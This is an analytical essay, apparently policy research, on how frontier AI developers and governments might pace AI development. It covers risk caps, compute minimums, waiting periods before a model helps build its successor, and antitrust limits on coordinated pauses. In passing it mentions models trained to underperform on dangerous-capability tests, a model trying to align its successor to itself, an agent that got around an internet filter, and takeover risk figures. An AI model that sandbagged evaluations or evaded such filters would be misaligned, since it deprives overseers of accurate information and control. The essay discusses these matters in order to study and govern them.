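Limits on internal use also slow research, because developers use their best models to build the next ones. Fortune (2026) reported in September that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing power a day to run AI agents, which comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time. A rule that barred staff from using a new model for a month would therefore slow research even if customers could already use the model.

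Developers do accept such limits in an emergency. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. It checked individual projects before letting them resume. In mid-August, a significant number of projects were still waiting for more secure systems, according to Help Net Security.

Outside access is harder to classify. It can expose secrets and reveal that a company is cutting back on safety, so a racing developer has reasons to refuse it. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's protocols limit what a rival could learn. The companies may be less willing to admit assessors who can delay a release or publish their findings without the company's permission.

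Law can change which precautions a company wants. Grey and Segerie point out that pharmaceutical companies also compete to reach the market first but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators reject drugs that lack the required tests, and companies that sell unsafe drugs risk enormous claims for damages. A drug company therefore can't gain a head start by skipping the tests, and its rivals face the same delay.

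### Should safety researchers favour cheap measures?

If developers drop demanding precautions, safety researchers might do more good by working on ones that are easy to adopt. Suppose three developers each add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. An easy measure that removes 30% of each developer's risk lowers the total by 9 points if all three adopt it. A demanding measure that removes 80% lowers the total by 8 points if only one developer adopts it.

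Precautions can also become less burdensome. A developer under pressure might have dropped Anthropic's classifiers when their overhead was 23.7%, but researchers cut it to about 1% while making the classifiers more effective. Similar work might shorten delays, for instance if developers tested a model throughout its training instead of waiting until the end.

Gan's paper on computing power also supports this view. In its main scenario, a regulator moves some chips from customers to safety research, with most of the extra safety work done early. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower, without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

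But Gan's regulator faces a limit on how much service customers can lose and a deadline for every new capability, so the result is weak evidence about what a long delay could achieve. A 51% chance of catastrophe is also still terrible, and far higher than the 6% under Gan's common rule for racing firms, which has no deadline. Racing developers may also cancel part of the benefit of a safeguard that demands little of them by going faster.

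In the example, the cheap measure leaves 21 of the original 30 points of risk, while the expensive one would leave 6 if all three developers adopted it. So a researcher who assumes developers will never accept a costly precaution may choose the better project for today's race but leave most of the risk unaddressed.

The developers' leaders doubt that the least burdensome measures are enough. Amodei supported laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, but by June 2026 he considered transparency alone insufficient. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree"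 to continue at full speed for much longer. If he is right, developers will need more time to work on alignment and monitoring, which efficient classifiers cannot provide.

Safeguards that slow a developer only slightly make most sense for dangers that researchers already know how to detect, such as a customer asking for help with a weapon. If nobody can check a system's aims, the main precaution may be to wait to train it until someone can. Researchers can still shorten that wait by finding better ways to check those aims.

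## How strict should a precaution be when the prize is uncertain?

A precaution that takes time can let a careless rival reach AGI first, and it is too strict if this does more harm than the precaution prevents. How much harm the rival would do depends partly on how much the winner gains, which nobody knows. This uncertainty doesn't always matter, because some precautions are worth taking even if the winner takes everything. Others are worth taking only if the prize is small.

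### Weighing safety against the lead

A simple rule can help to tell which precautions are which. It is an illustration constructed for this purpose, not a published result, and it uses four quantities:

- *S* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the strict precaution.
- *L* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe without it.
- *q* is the added chance that the strict precaution lets a careless outsider arrive first.
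- *f* is the share of AGI's value that the decision-maker loses if the outsider arrives first.

An outsider is anyone the precaution doesn't bind. The rule assumes outsiders take no strict precautions, so their chance of avoiding catastrophe is also *L*.

Count a safe AGI built by the careful developer as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. Without the precaution, the expected value is *L*. With it, the careful developer still arrives first with probability 1 − q, which is worth *S*, and the outsider arrives first with probability *q*, which is worth (1 − f)L. The strict precaution is therefore better when (1 − q)S + q(1 − f)L is greater than *L*, or:

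q < (S − L) ÷ (S − (1 − f)L)

Suppose a precaution cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so *S* is 0.6 and *L* is 0.25. If half the value is at stake, the limit on *q* is 0.35 ÷ 0.475, or about 74%. The table gives the limit for other values of *f* and for a precaution that cuts the risk from 25% to 10%.

| Effect on the risk of catastrophe | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
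| Falls from 75% to 40% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 58% |
| Falls from 25% to 10% | 100% | 67% | 29% | 17% |

If arriving first brings no advantage, *f* is 0 and a strict precaution is never worse under this rule. The limits are higher when the danger is greater, because a developer that accepts a 75% chance of catastrophe by rushing probably won't survive to benefit from the prize.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competition between countries, measures the winner's advantage on a similar scale, from 0 for no advantage to 1 for winner-takes-all. Governments in the model either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a pause removes all the danger, these figures put the limit on *q* at 26% when *f* is 0.5 and 15% when *f* is 1.

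Someone who is unsure about the prize can average *f* over the possible outcomes. If there is a one in four chance that the winner takes everything, and otherwise the winner gains no advantage, *f* is 0.25, and the limits are 85% for the larger danger and 44% for the smaller one. This works only if *q* is the same in both cases, but an outsider that expects to win everything will probably try harder to overtake.

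### When a mistake about the prize matters

If *q* is below the limit for *f* = 1, the strict precaution is better whatever the prize is. A developer that could cut its risk from 75% to 40% would therefore not need to settle how large the prize is unless strictness raised the outsider's chance of winning by more than 58 percentage points.

For the precaution that cuts the risk from 25% to 10%, beliefs about the prize start to matter at a much lower *q*. Suppose *q* is 20%. A developer that believes the winner takes everything will reject the precaution. If *f* is really 0.1, its expected value is 0.75, when accepting the precaution would have made it 0.855. The opposite mistake loses less expected value. A developer that believes *f* is 0.1 will accept the precaution, and if the winner really takes everything, its expected value is 0.72 instead of 0.75.

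When *q* is 40%, underestimating the prize leads to a loss of 0.21, compared with 0.06 for overestimating it. So a developer that can't tell how large the prize is should look for ways to keep *q* low, for instance by protecting its model from theft or supporting rules that also bind its rivals.

Some precautions barely affect *q*. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* points out that a government can make it easier to report incidents, or clarify who is liable for harm, without slowing domestic progress. A short delay may not raise *q* much either. In Gan's contest between three evenly matched firms, a six-week delay lowers a firm's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. If *q* is 2.5%, a precaution that cuts the risk from 25% to 23% is worth taking even if *f* is 1.

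The value of *f* also depends on who is deciding. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, Anthropic's shareholders may lose a lot, but the public loses little unless OpenAI is less careful or would use AGI worse. A company that counts its own profits when applying the rule will therefore accept less strict precautions than a government should require of it.

A package of precautions can also pass the rule and still be stricter than it should be. Suppose the winner takes everything. One measure cuts the risk from 25% to 12% and has a *q* of 2%. Adding a long delay cuts the risk to 10% but raises *q* to 10%. The whole package is worth 0.81, compared with 0.75 for doing nothing and 0.86 for the first measure alone. A developer should therefore test each addition separately and stop when the next one would lower the value.

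### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait. If a year's delay reduces the value of AGI by 3%, the limit for the precaution that cuts the risk from 25% to 10% falls from 17% to 14% when *f* is 1. Someone who expects AGI to cure major diseases quickly would estimate a much larger loss from waiting. Once this loss is included, strictness can be a mistake even when *f* is 0, if the precaution hardly reduces the risk.

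The outsider may also be more reckless than a lax version of the careful developer. If the outsider's chance of causing a catastrophe is 50% rather than 25%, the limit on *q* falls to about 38%, even when being first brings no advantage. The careful developer then has a reason to win apart from the prize, because winning keeps the more reckless outsider from reaching AGI first.

Restraint might also lead the outsider to copy the precaution or take the chance to get ahead. The rule treats *q* as fixed, so anyone using it should account for the outsider's response when estimating *q*.

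### Where the risk figures come from

The fall from 75% to 40% comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026. The project's forecasters put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% in an 18-month takeoff at full speed, and at around 40% if the US government capped each company's risk while staying ahead of China. They give these figures as an example and say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

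The fall from 25% to 10% is Gan's lower case. The 25% is Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 forecast of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan considers it cautious for a full-speed takeoff, because the forecast also covers futures in which no such takeoff happens. Gan calculated the 10% from the 25% by assuming that the cap would reduce the total hazard by about 63%, the same proportion as in the AI Futures Project's example.

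Both cases therefore use the same guess about how well a cap on risk would work. If the cap reduced the hazard by only half as much, the risk would fall from 25% to about 18%, and the limit on *q* when *f* is 1 would be about 9% instead of 17%.

### Capping the risk itself

Most ways of slowing AI act on something regulators can count, such as chips or months. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to cap the risk itself. Such a cap could build on a process described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), in which an independent third party reviews a developer's safety case before a board or regulator uses it to make a decision.

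In the AI Futures Project's version, the government appoints several outside assessors and gives them the same access as employees. Each assessor estimates how much existential risk a company will cause over a coming period. The government takes a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and requires each company to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

The forecasters get this figure by dividing a 40% total risk among three companies, which comes to just under 1% a month for each over 18 months. The same total would allow only about 0.6% a month if the takeoff lasted 30 months. The forecasters would set the monthly maximum above the average, because the later stages of takeoff are probably more dangerous than the early ones. Even 1% is extremely high by the standards of other industries. As they point out, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion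 chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk cap gives a company reason to take precautions that a speed limit does not. If the company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, slowing down helps, but stopping use of that model matters more. The company could also stay under the cap by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or by spending more on monitoring. If it had a strong safety case, it could go faster.

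A cap on near-term risk depends on assessors, who have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The AI Futures Project notes that an existing risk assessment by METR contains no such numbers. Companies will press assessors for low estimates. A hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes, and it would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. The AI Futures Project also warns that the cap may do little to encourage alignment research that pays off years later.

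Assessors may also have trouble publishing what they find. In *total research transparency would be nice*, someone who ran a months-long assessment of loss-of-control risk at several companies complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify each piece of information before they share it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals objected that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it when an audit might slow its training.

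Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, would give the government a larger role. Under its framework, the government sets binding standards on a fixed cycle, does most of the checking, and accredits private verifiers. In the final phase, it assigns one verifier to each area of risk. This makes it harder for companies to shop for a lenient verifier, but makes the system depend more on the government's competence and good faith.

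### A cap on risk can take too long

A government may want to promise both that risk will stay below a cap and that the delay won't use up its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that it can promise both only if safety research is productive enough. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Gan's version of the cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's example, each halving takes 2.9 months even if every chip goes to safety research, which means the work takes at least 17 months.

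The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Adding that year to an 18-month takeoff gives companies 30 months, so they might be able to keep both promises. But if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan inferred, the 17 months of work would take more than 30 months, and companies could not keep both.

Even above that level, companies also need time and chips to build the stronger models. Gan found one schedule that works if productivity is at least 69% of the inferred figure. Under it, companies spend the first year entirely on safety research. Computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of their chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8% or less, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13%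 of the value they would have received over five years.

A company that slowed down whenever it reached the cap would use exactly a year of its lead at the inferred productivity. It would need 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A cap that looks safe can therefore have a very high *q* in the decision rule if safety research goes badly.

The cap also limits total risk less than it seems to. Three companies that each ran a 1.6% risk every month for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe between them, slightly more than at full speed. In Gan's simulations, the companies stay far below the cap for most of that time, but the rule doesn't require them to. A limit on total risk over the whole takeoff would prevent risk from accumulating this way.

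### When extra safety work makes firms speed up

A government could instead require companies to spend more on safety research. But if it doesn't also regulate their speed, they may cancel part of the benefit by going faster, since safer models give them less reason to delay.

When Gan raises every firm's safety share from 5% to 10% of its computing power, racing firms raise their capability research from 50% to 59%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 67.5%. At a safety share of 25%, firms raise capability research to 75%, and the risk is 53.6%. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have been about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%, so speeding up cancels about a quarter of the benefit of the higher safety share.

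At that point the firms have taken every chip from their customers. They lose no money by doing this because the model leaves out revenue from customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less. But a company that expects an enormous prize may be willing to lose some sales for it, and investors who share its expectations may cover the losses.

A government can prevent the offset by also limiting capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving their models. Gan tests a slightly looser version, with 25% for safety and 7.7% for capability research. This lengthens the takeoff to 30 months, and the risk is about 17% by Gan's formulas, compared with 53.6% when the government sets only the safety share. Much of the difference comes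 from the extra year.

### Fixed requirements

Minimum shares of computing power stay fixed whatever happens to the models or the rivals. Their main advantage is that everyone knows roughly how long they will delay AI. In Gan's model, the delay is the same whether safety research succeeds or fails, and only the risk changes. A cap on risk keeps the risk below a set level, but the length of the delay varies.

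Gan compared these rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk cap ranged from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase. However, if safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk by about five points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models.

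A fixed requirement doesn't depend on what a developer believes about the prize. A company that overestimates the prize has to meet the same requirement as everyone else, although it has more reason to cheat. The people who set the requirement can still make a mistake. If they allow for a year's delay when the real lead is four months and the winner takes everything, an outsider will overtake the companies that comply.

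Companies could cheat by labelling capability research as safety research, which is easy because many projects serve both purposes. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that hid capability research there would then be funding work that its competitors could use. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. Companies could also get around the minimum for customers by paying an outside firm to generate training data with their models, so the project would ban them from buying such data.

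A requirement can also be written before anyone is able to meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework on these grounds, saying it looks like a list of duties but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, a law that requires outside audits achieves little until there are qualified auditors.

### Requirements that depend on capability

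A requirement can instead take effect when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, as in the developers' own safety frameworks. Governments have used the amount of training computation as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and a US order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10^26.

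Capability triggers still work well when developers misjudge the prize, because a model that can break into a power grid is dangerous whether or not its owner gains anything by building it first. They also avoid slowing down harmless models. But dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. A company that finds a more efficient training method can build a dangerous model without reaching a threshold for computing power. A company could also train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often catch this by training the model further on the tested skills and seeing whether its scores jump. It also proposes private tests that companies can't prepare for. Auditors would have to test unreleased models too, because a threshold that applies only at release lets a company keep its strongest model for research.

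The AI Futures Project also proposes a limit based on a model's age, which avoids having to measure capability. Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule barely slows research. If AI is rapidly improving itself, the rule slows that improvement a lot. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule without expecting to lose much.

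Companies might dispute when a model "finished" training, since they often keep adjusting models for months. People also disagree about whether the age limit delays AI at the right stage. Most of the delay comes late in the takeoff, which the forecasters want because AI could help with alignment by then. Gan finds that late delay works well if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if the danger continues after the takeoff. Otherwise it mainly prolongs the most dangerous period. If safety research achieved nothing, the age limit would raise the risk by about 17 points, three times as much as minimum shares would.

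### Requirements that depend on the lead

The last kind of trigger is how close the nearest rival is. The AI Futures Project would relax its cap on risk if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. Some company frameworks similarly let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival does.

Such a trigger is the most vulnerable to mistakes about the prize because it gives up safety to stay ahead. If being first is worth little, relaxing the precaution adds danger and gains almost nothing. Even if the winner takes everything, the decision rule gives little reason to relax early. If a precaution cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, relaxing it is justified only when *q* passes 58%. If it cuts the risk from 25% to 10%, the threshold is 17%, so a close rival could justify relaxing it.

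A lead trigger is also easy to manipulate. Companies know more than the government about how close the race is, and they benefit if officials think a rival is about to overtake them. Even if everyone is honest, the choice of measure matters a lot. The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind in capability, but expects it to need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models. A government that used the four-month figure would allow about a third as much delay as one that used the year. Officials could reduce both problems by having someone other than the companies measure the lead, and by deciding in advance how large *q* must be before they relax any precautions.

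### Starting before the answers are known

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term and build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. That approach suits an uncertain prize, because a government doesn't give up its lead for a danger that may be years away. But it works only if the government acts once regulation becomes necessary. The AI Futures Project warns that officials might change their minds, or might agree that AI had reached a dangerous level only after it had passed that level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may prefer to keep racing if their AI's capabilities are already far ahead of safety, which is another reason not to wait too long.

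A government can start with a small fixed requirement and add triggers as it learns to measure capability and risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) combines the two for a government-run project, which would have to report at regular intervals and whenever it passed certain thresholds. A developer that hid a model's abilities would still have to file the regular report.

The AI Futures Project would first require companies to use about 5% of their computing power for published safety research. It chose a figure low enough that little harm would follow even if companies used all of that computing power to improve their models. It would then adjust the publication rules until the research seemed to be making AI safer without improving capabilities too much, and only after that raise the minimum to about 25%. At 5%, *q* is close to zero, so the government can start without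 first working out how much the winner of the race will gain.

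## What should a rule that binds every developer contain?

A rule that binds every developer has to apply before a model's release, because companies use unreleased models to build the next ones. The main current laws require testing, disclosure and incident reports, but none limits how fast a company may make its AI more capable. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for a law with a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. A few hours later, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards that would limit how far AI can surpass people.

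### Five principles for a law

Amodei wants any law on frontier AI to contain at least five elements. The details are in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), which is in Japanese, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece.

1. Risk assessments. A company assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model and before its own staff use the model, as well as before release. It discloses serious incidents to the public, but can share sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators alone.
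2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They also test how well the company protects its weights and research secrets. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the government can block its release, training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company admits them, whether they come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
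4. A speed limit. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency can lengthen the wait considerably.
5. Pacing. An agency sets levels of capability, and the safety and security standards a model must meet at each level. It can block the training or deployment of a model that falls short, even if the model poses no imminent danger.

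Amodei wants this federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule.

In June, Anthropic's CEO proposed a narrower rule, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). It would have required testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and allowed the government to block a model's deployment. His November proposal also covers training and internal use, where several of the year's incidents happened, including the attack on Hugging Face.

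Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts that they would change much as they stand. The leading companies already test their models, and a company could meet the law with a risk report that revealed nothing important. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California law and kept a separate policy. The government's power to block a model would make a report harder to ignore, but only if the law also specified which findings lead to a block.

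### How much a waiting period slows research

Anthropic's own version of the speed limit lasts 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer over time. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Staff can still use the new model for safety and security research once the company confirms it is safe to use internally. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

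The wait delays the next model by less than the full length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose research is 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they would have done in 60 days with the new one, so the next model is delayed by 30 days. In general, the delay is the length of the wait multiplied by 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one.

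| How much faster the new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

These figures are for cases where the old model can't finish the job before the wait ends. Like the AI Futures Project's nine-month age limit, a waiting period slows research only a little if new models barely help with it, and much more if they speed it up a lot.

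Requiring every model to wait before it helps to build its successor also limits how many times AI can improve itself in a year, to at most 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Even 26 improvements a year could allow very fast progress, and Amodei presents the 14-day wait only as a first step towards a speed limit. The nine-month age limit would be far stricter than anything he suggests.

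A company could try to avoid the waiting period by improving its model in small steps, none of which made it "significantly" more capable. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small improvements are counted together. The exception for safety work is harder to enforce, since many projects contribute to both safety and capability.

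### OpenAI's moving limits

Altman and Brockman's OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, sets out two principles, one of which is a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. It would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

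The other principle is a series of capability thresholds, with a company having to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI chose this test because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

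The thresholds closely resemble Amodei's fifth principle, but OpenAI's limit relative to people could be stricter than anything in his plan. It might require a company to stop even if the company had met every safety standard and could continue under Amodei's law.

It is unclear how strict the limit would be in practice. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it and what would happen to a company that didn't. If companies decide for themselves how confident in safety they must be to raise the limit, they can raise it whenever they want to exceed it.

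OpenAI wants shared standards partly because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It writes that its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Voluntary standards would reduce this uncertainty only if someone outside the companies could check whether they were being followed.

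### What to limit

A common rule can limit research computing power, training runs, internal use of new models or measured capability.

Computing power is the easiest to measure. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei considers a cap on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but would rather block models that lack adequate safeguards. A cap slows safe and dangerous projects alike, and it restricts them less as methods improve. If researchers learn to do twice as much with the same chips, a fixed cap allows twice as much progress.

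The AI Futures Project lists four options for pacing American developers, and the simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. A government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to run finished models. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits of AI.

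Training runs are large and expensive, and each has a start date, so an evaluator inside the company can see one begin. A rule that required approval for each run would apply early enough to cover incidents like the one on 20 September, when an agent in training at OpenAI got around a filter on its internet access. But companies keep improving models after pretraining, in stages they can repeat or extend. The law would have to define which of these stages count as a new run, or a company could avoid needing new approval by keeping one run going indefinitely.

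Limits on internal use, such as the waiting period, directly slow the process by which AI speeds up AI research. But they are hard to enforce from outside, because only someone with access to a company's records can tell which model its researchers are using.

Limits on measured capability target the danger most directly. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system that Amodei has suggested, in which a model that reaches a certain threshold cannot advance further until its developer shows that it has specific safety properties. This rewards good safety work, since a company with strong evidence loses little time. But it requires a measure of capability that every company accepts and none can easily manipulate.

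No single limit is enough, because companies can shift their effort to whatever the rule doesn't restrict. If a law restricted only training runs, a company could use its spare chips to let existing models reason for longer. If the law restricted only internal use, the company could train a larger model with its older tools. A government could begin with the waiting period, since it would only have to judge whether a model is significantly better than the last one. It could add capability thresholds once it can measure the capabilities.

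### Measuring pace

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If it gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4 each time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If it gives the correct piece a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. For a text of *n* pieces, where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct piece and so on:

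perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ" and has decided to publish its own progress over time, although competitors could learn from the figures. One advantage for a regulator is that a company can track perplexity during pretraining, before there is a finished model to test, because pretraining consists largely of teaching a model to predict text.

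Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has 4. An auditor could correct for this by testing both models on the same hidden text and calculating the score per character.

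Pachocki's other caveat, that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, is harder to deal with. A company that faced a limit on perplexity alone could stay within it and still improve its model by teaching it to reason for longer. OpenAI proposes using perplexity with other evaluations, which would help. OpenAI would also need to let outsiders check its results, since Diario TI reports that they come from internal code and nobody else can verify them. Amodei has nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one.

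METR tracks the pace of AI progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would roughly double during a 90-day waiting period. A rule could, for instance, require stronger safeguards at each doubling. But by May, the strongest models had horizons of at least 16 hours, and METR considered measurements above that length unreliable with its existing tasks, so a rule based on those tasks would have stopped working within months.

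Other measures also reach a ceiling. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. That share can't rise much further, however fast research becomes. An agency would do better to follow several measures and require new safeguards when any one of them passes its threshold, because a company would then have to keep every measure below its threshold to avoid the rule.

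### What the law already requires

Among current laws, the EU AI Act gives a regulator the most power over frontier models. A developer whose model passes the Act's threshold of 10^25 training calculations must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. These duties took effect in August 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed other duties in the Act, on high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 and August 2028.

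The Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can therefore block a model from the European market, but a company could still keep a recalled model in its American laboratory and use it to build the next one.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the most of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law therefore covers unreleased models only by requiring information about them.

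New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety practices and to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills, all of which Anthropic supported.

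The European, Californian and New York laws do not limit research computing power or how fast models improve. They also do not make a company wait before using a new model to help build its successor, and neither state requires approval before training or release. Tests and reports take some time, but a company that can afford more staff can do much of this work while it trains the model. Amodei's first three principles would extend duties that already exist in some form, while his speed limit would be new.

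### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could agree to slow down without waiting for a new law, but such an agreement between competitors may be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised this problem after Anthropic mentioned a possible coordinated, verified pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers would get worse products than they would have under competition. A court might treat this like an agreement between manufacturers to make fewer goods.

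A safety motive may not make an agreement to limit competition legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry couldn't replace that decision with its own view of public safety. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous would be relying on a similar argument.

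There are several ways around the problem:

- Congress can require the slowdown. Each company then obeys the law and doesn't need an agreement with its rivals.
- Congress can exempt certain kinds of cooperation. Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for work on safety, along with government help in organising the discussions.
- Companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance. The department can state that it doesn't intend to sue, but customers and state governments still could.
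- Each company can slow down by its own decision, as Anthropic did, and publish what it has done.

Companies can also cooperate on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Sharing a method for detecting deception is much less likely to harm competition than setting a common date for the next training run. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide for developers considering such cooperation. Courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, so Anthropic and OpenAI could lobby together for a waiting period that they might not be allowed to arrange themselves.

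Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer Amodei's approach to the one OpenAI describes. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's post relies on standards that developers share and gives governments no specific role. If those standards limited how capable each company's models could become, the companies would probably need an antitrust exemption.

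### Who benefits from the rule?

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation to keep competitors out. According to UA.News, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of regulatory capture, which happens when companies shape their industry's rules to protect themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only established laboratories can afford the lawyers that such rules require, so they will write the rules and shut everyone else out.

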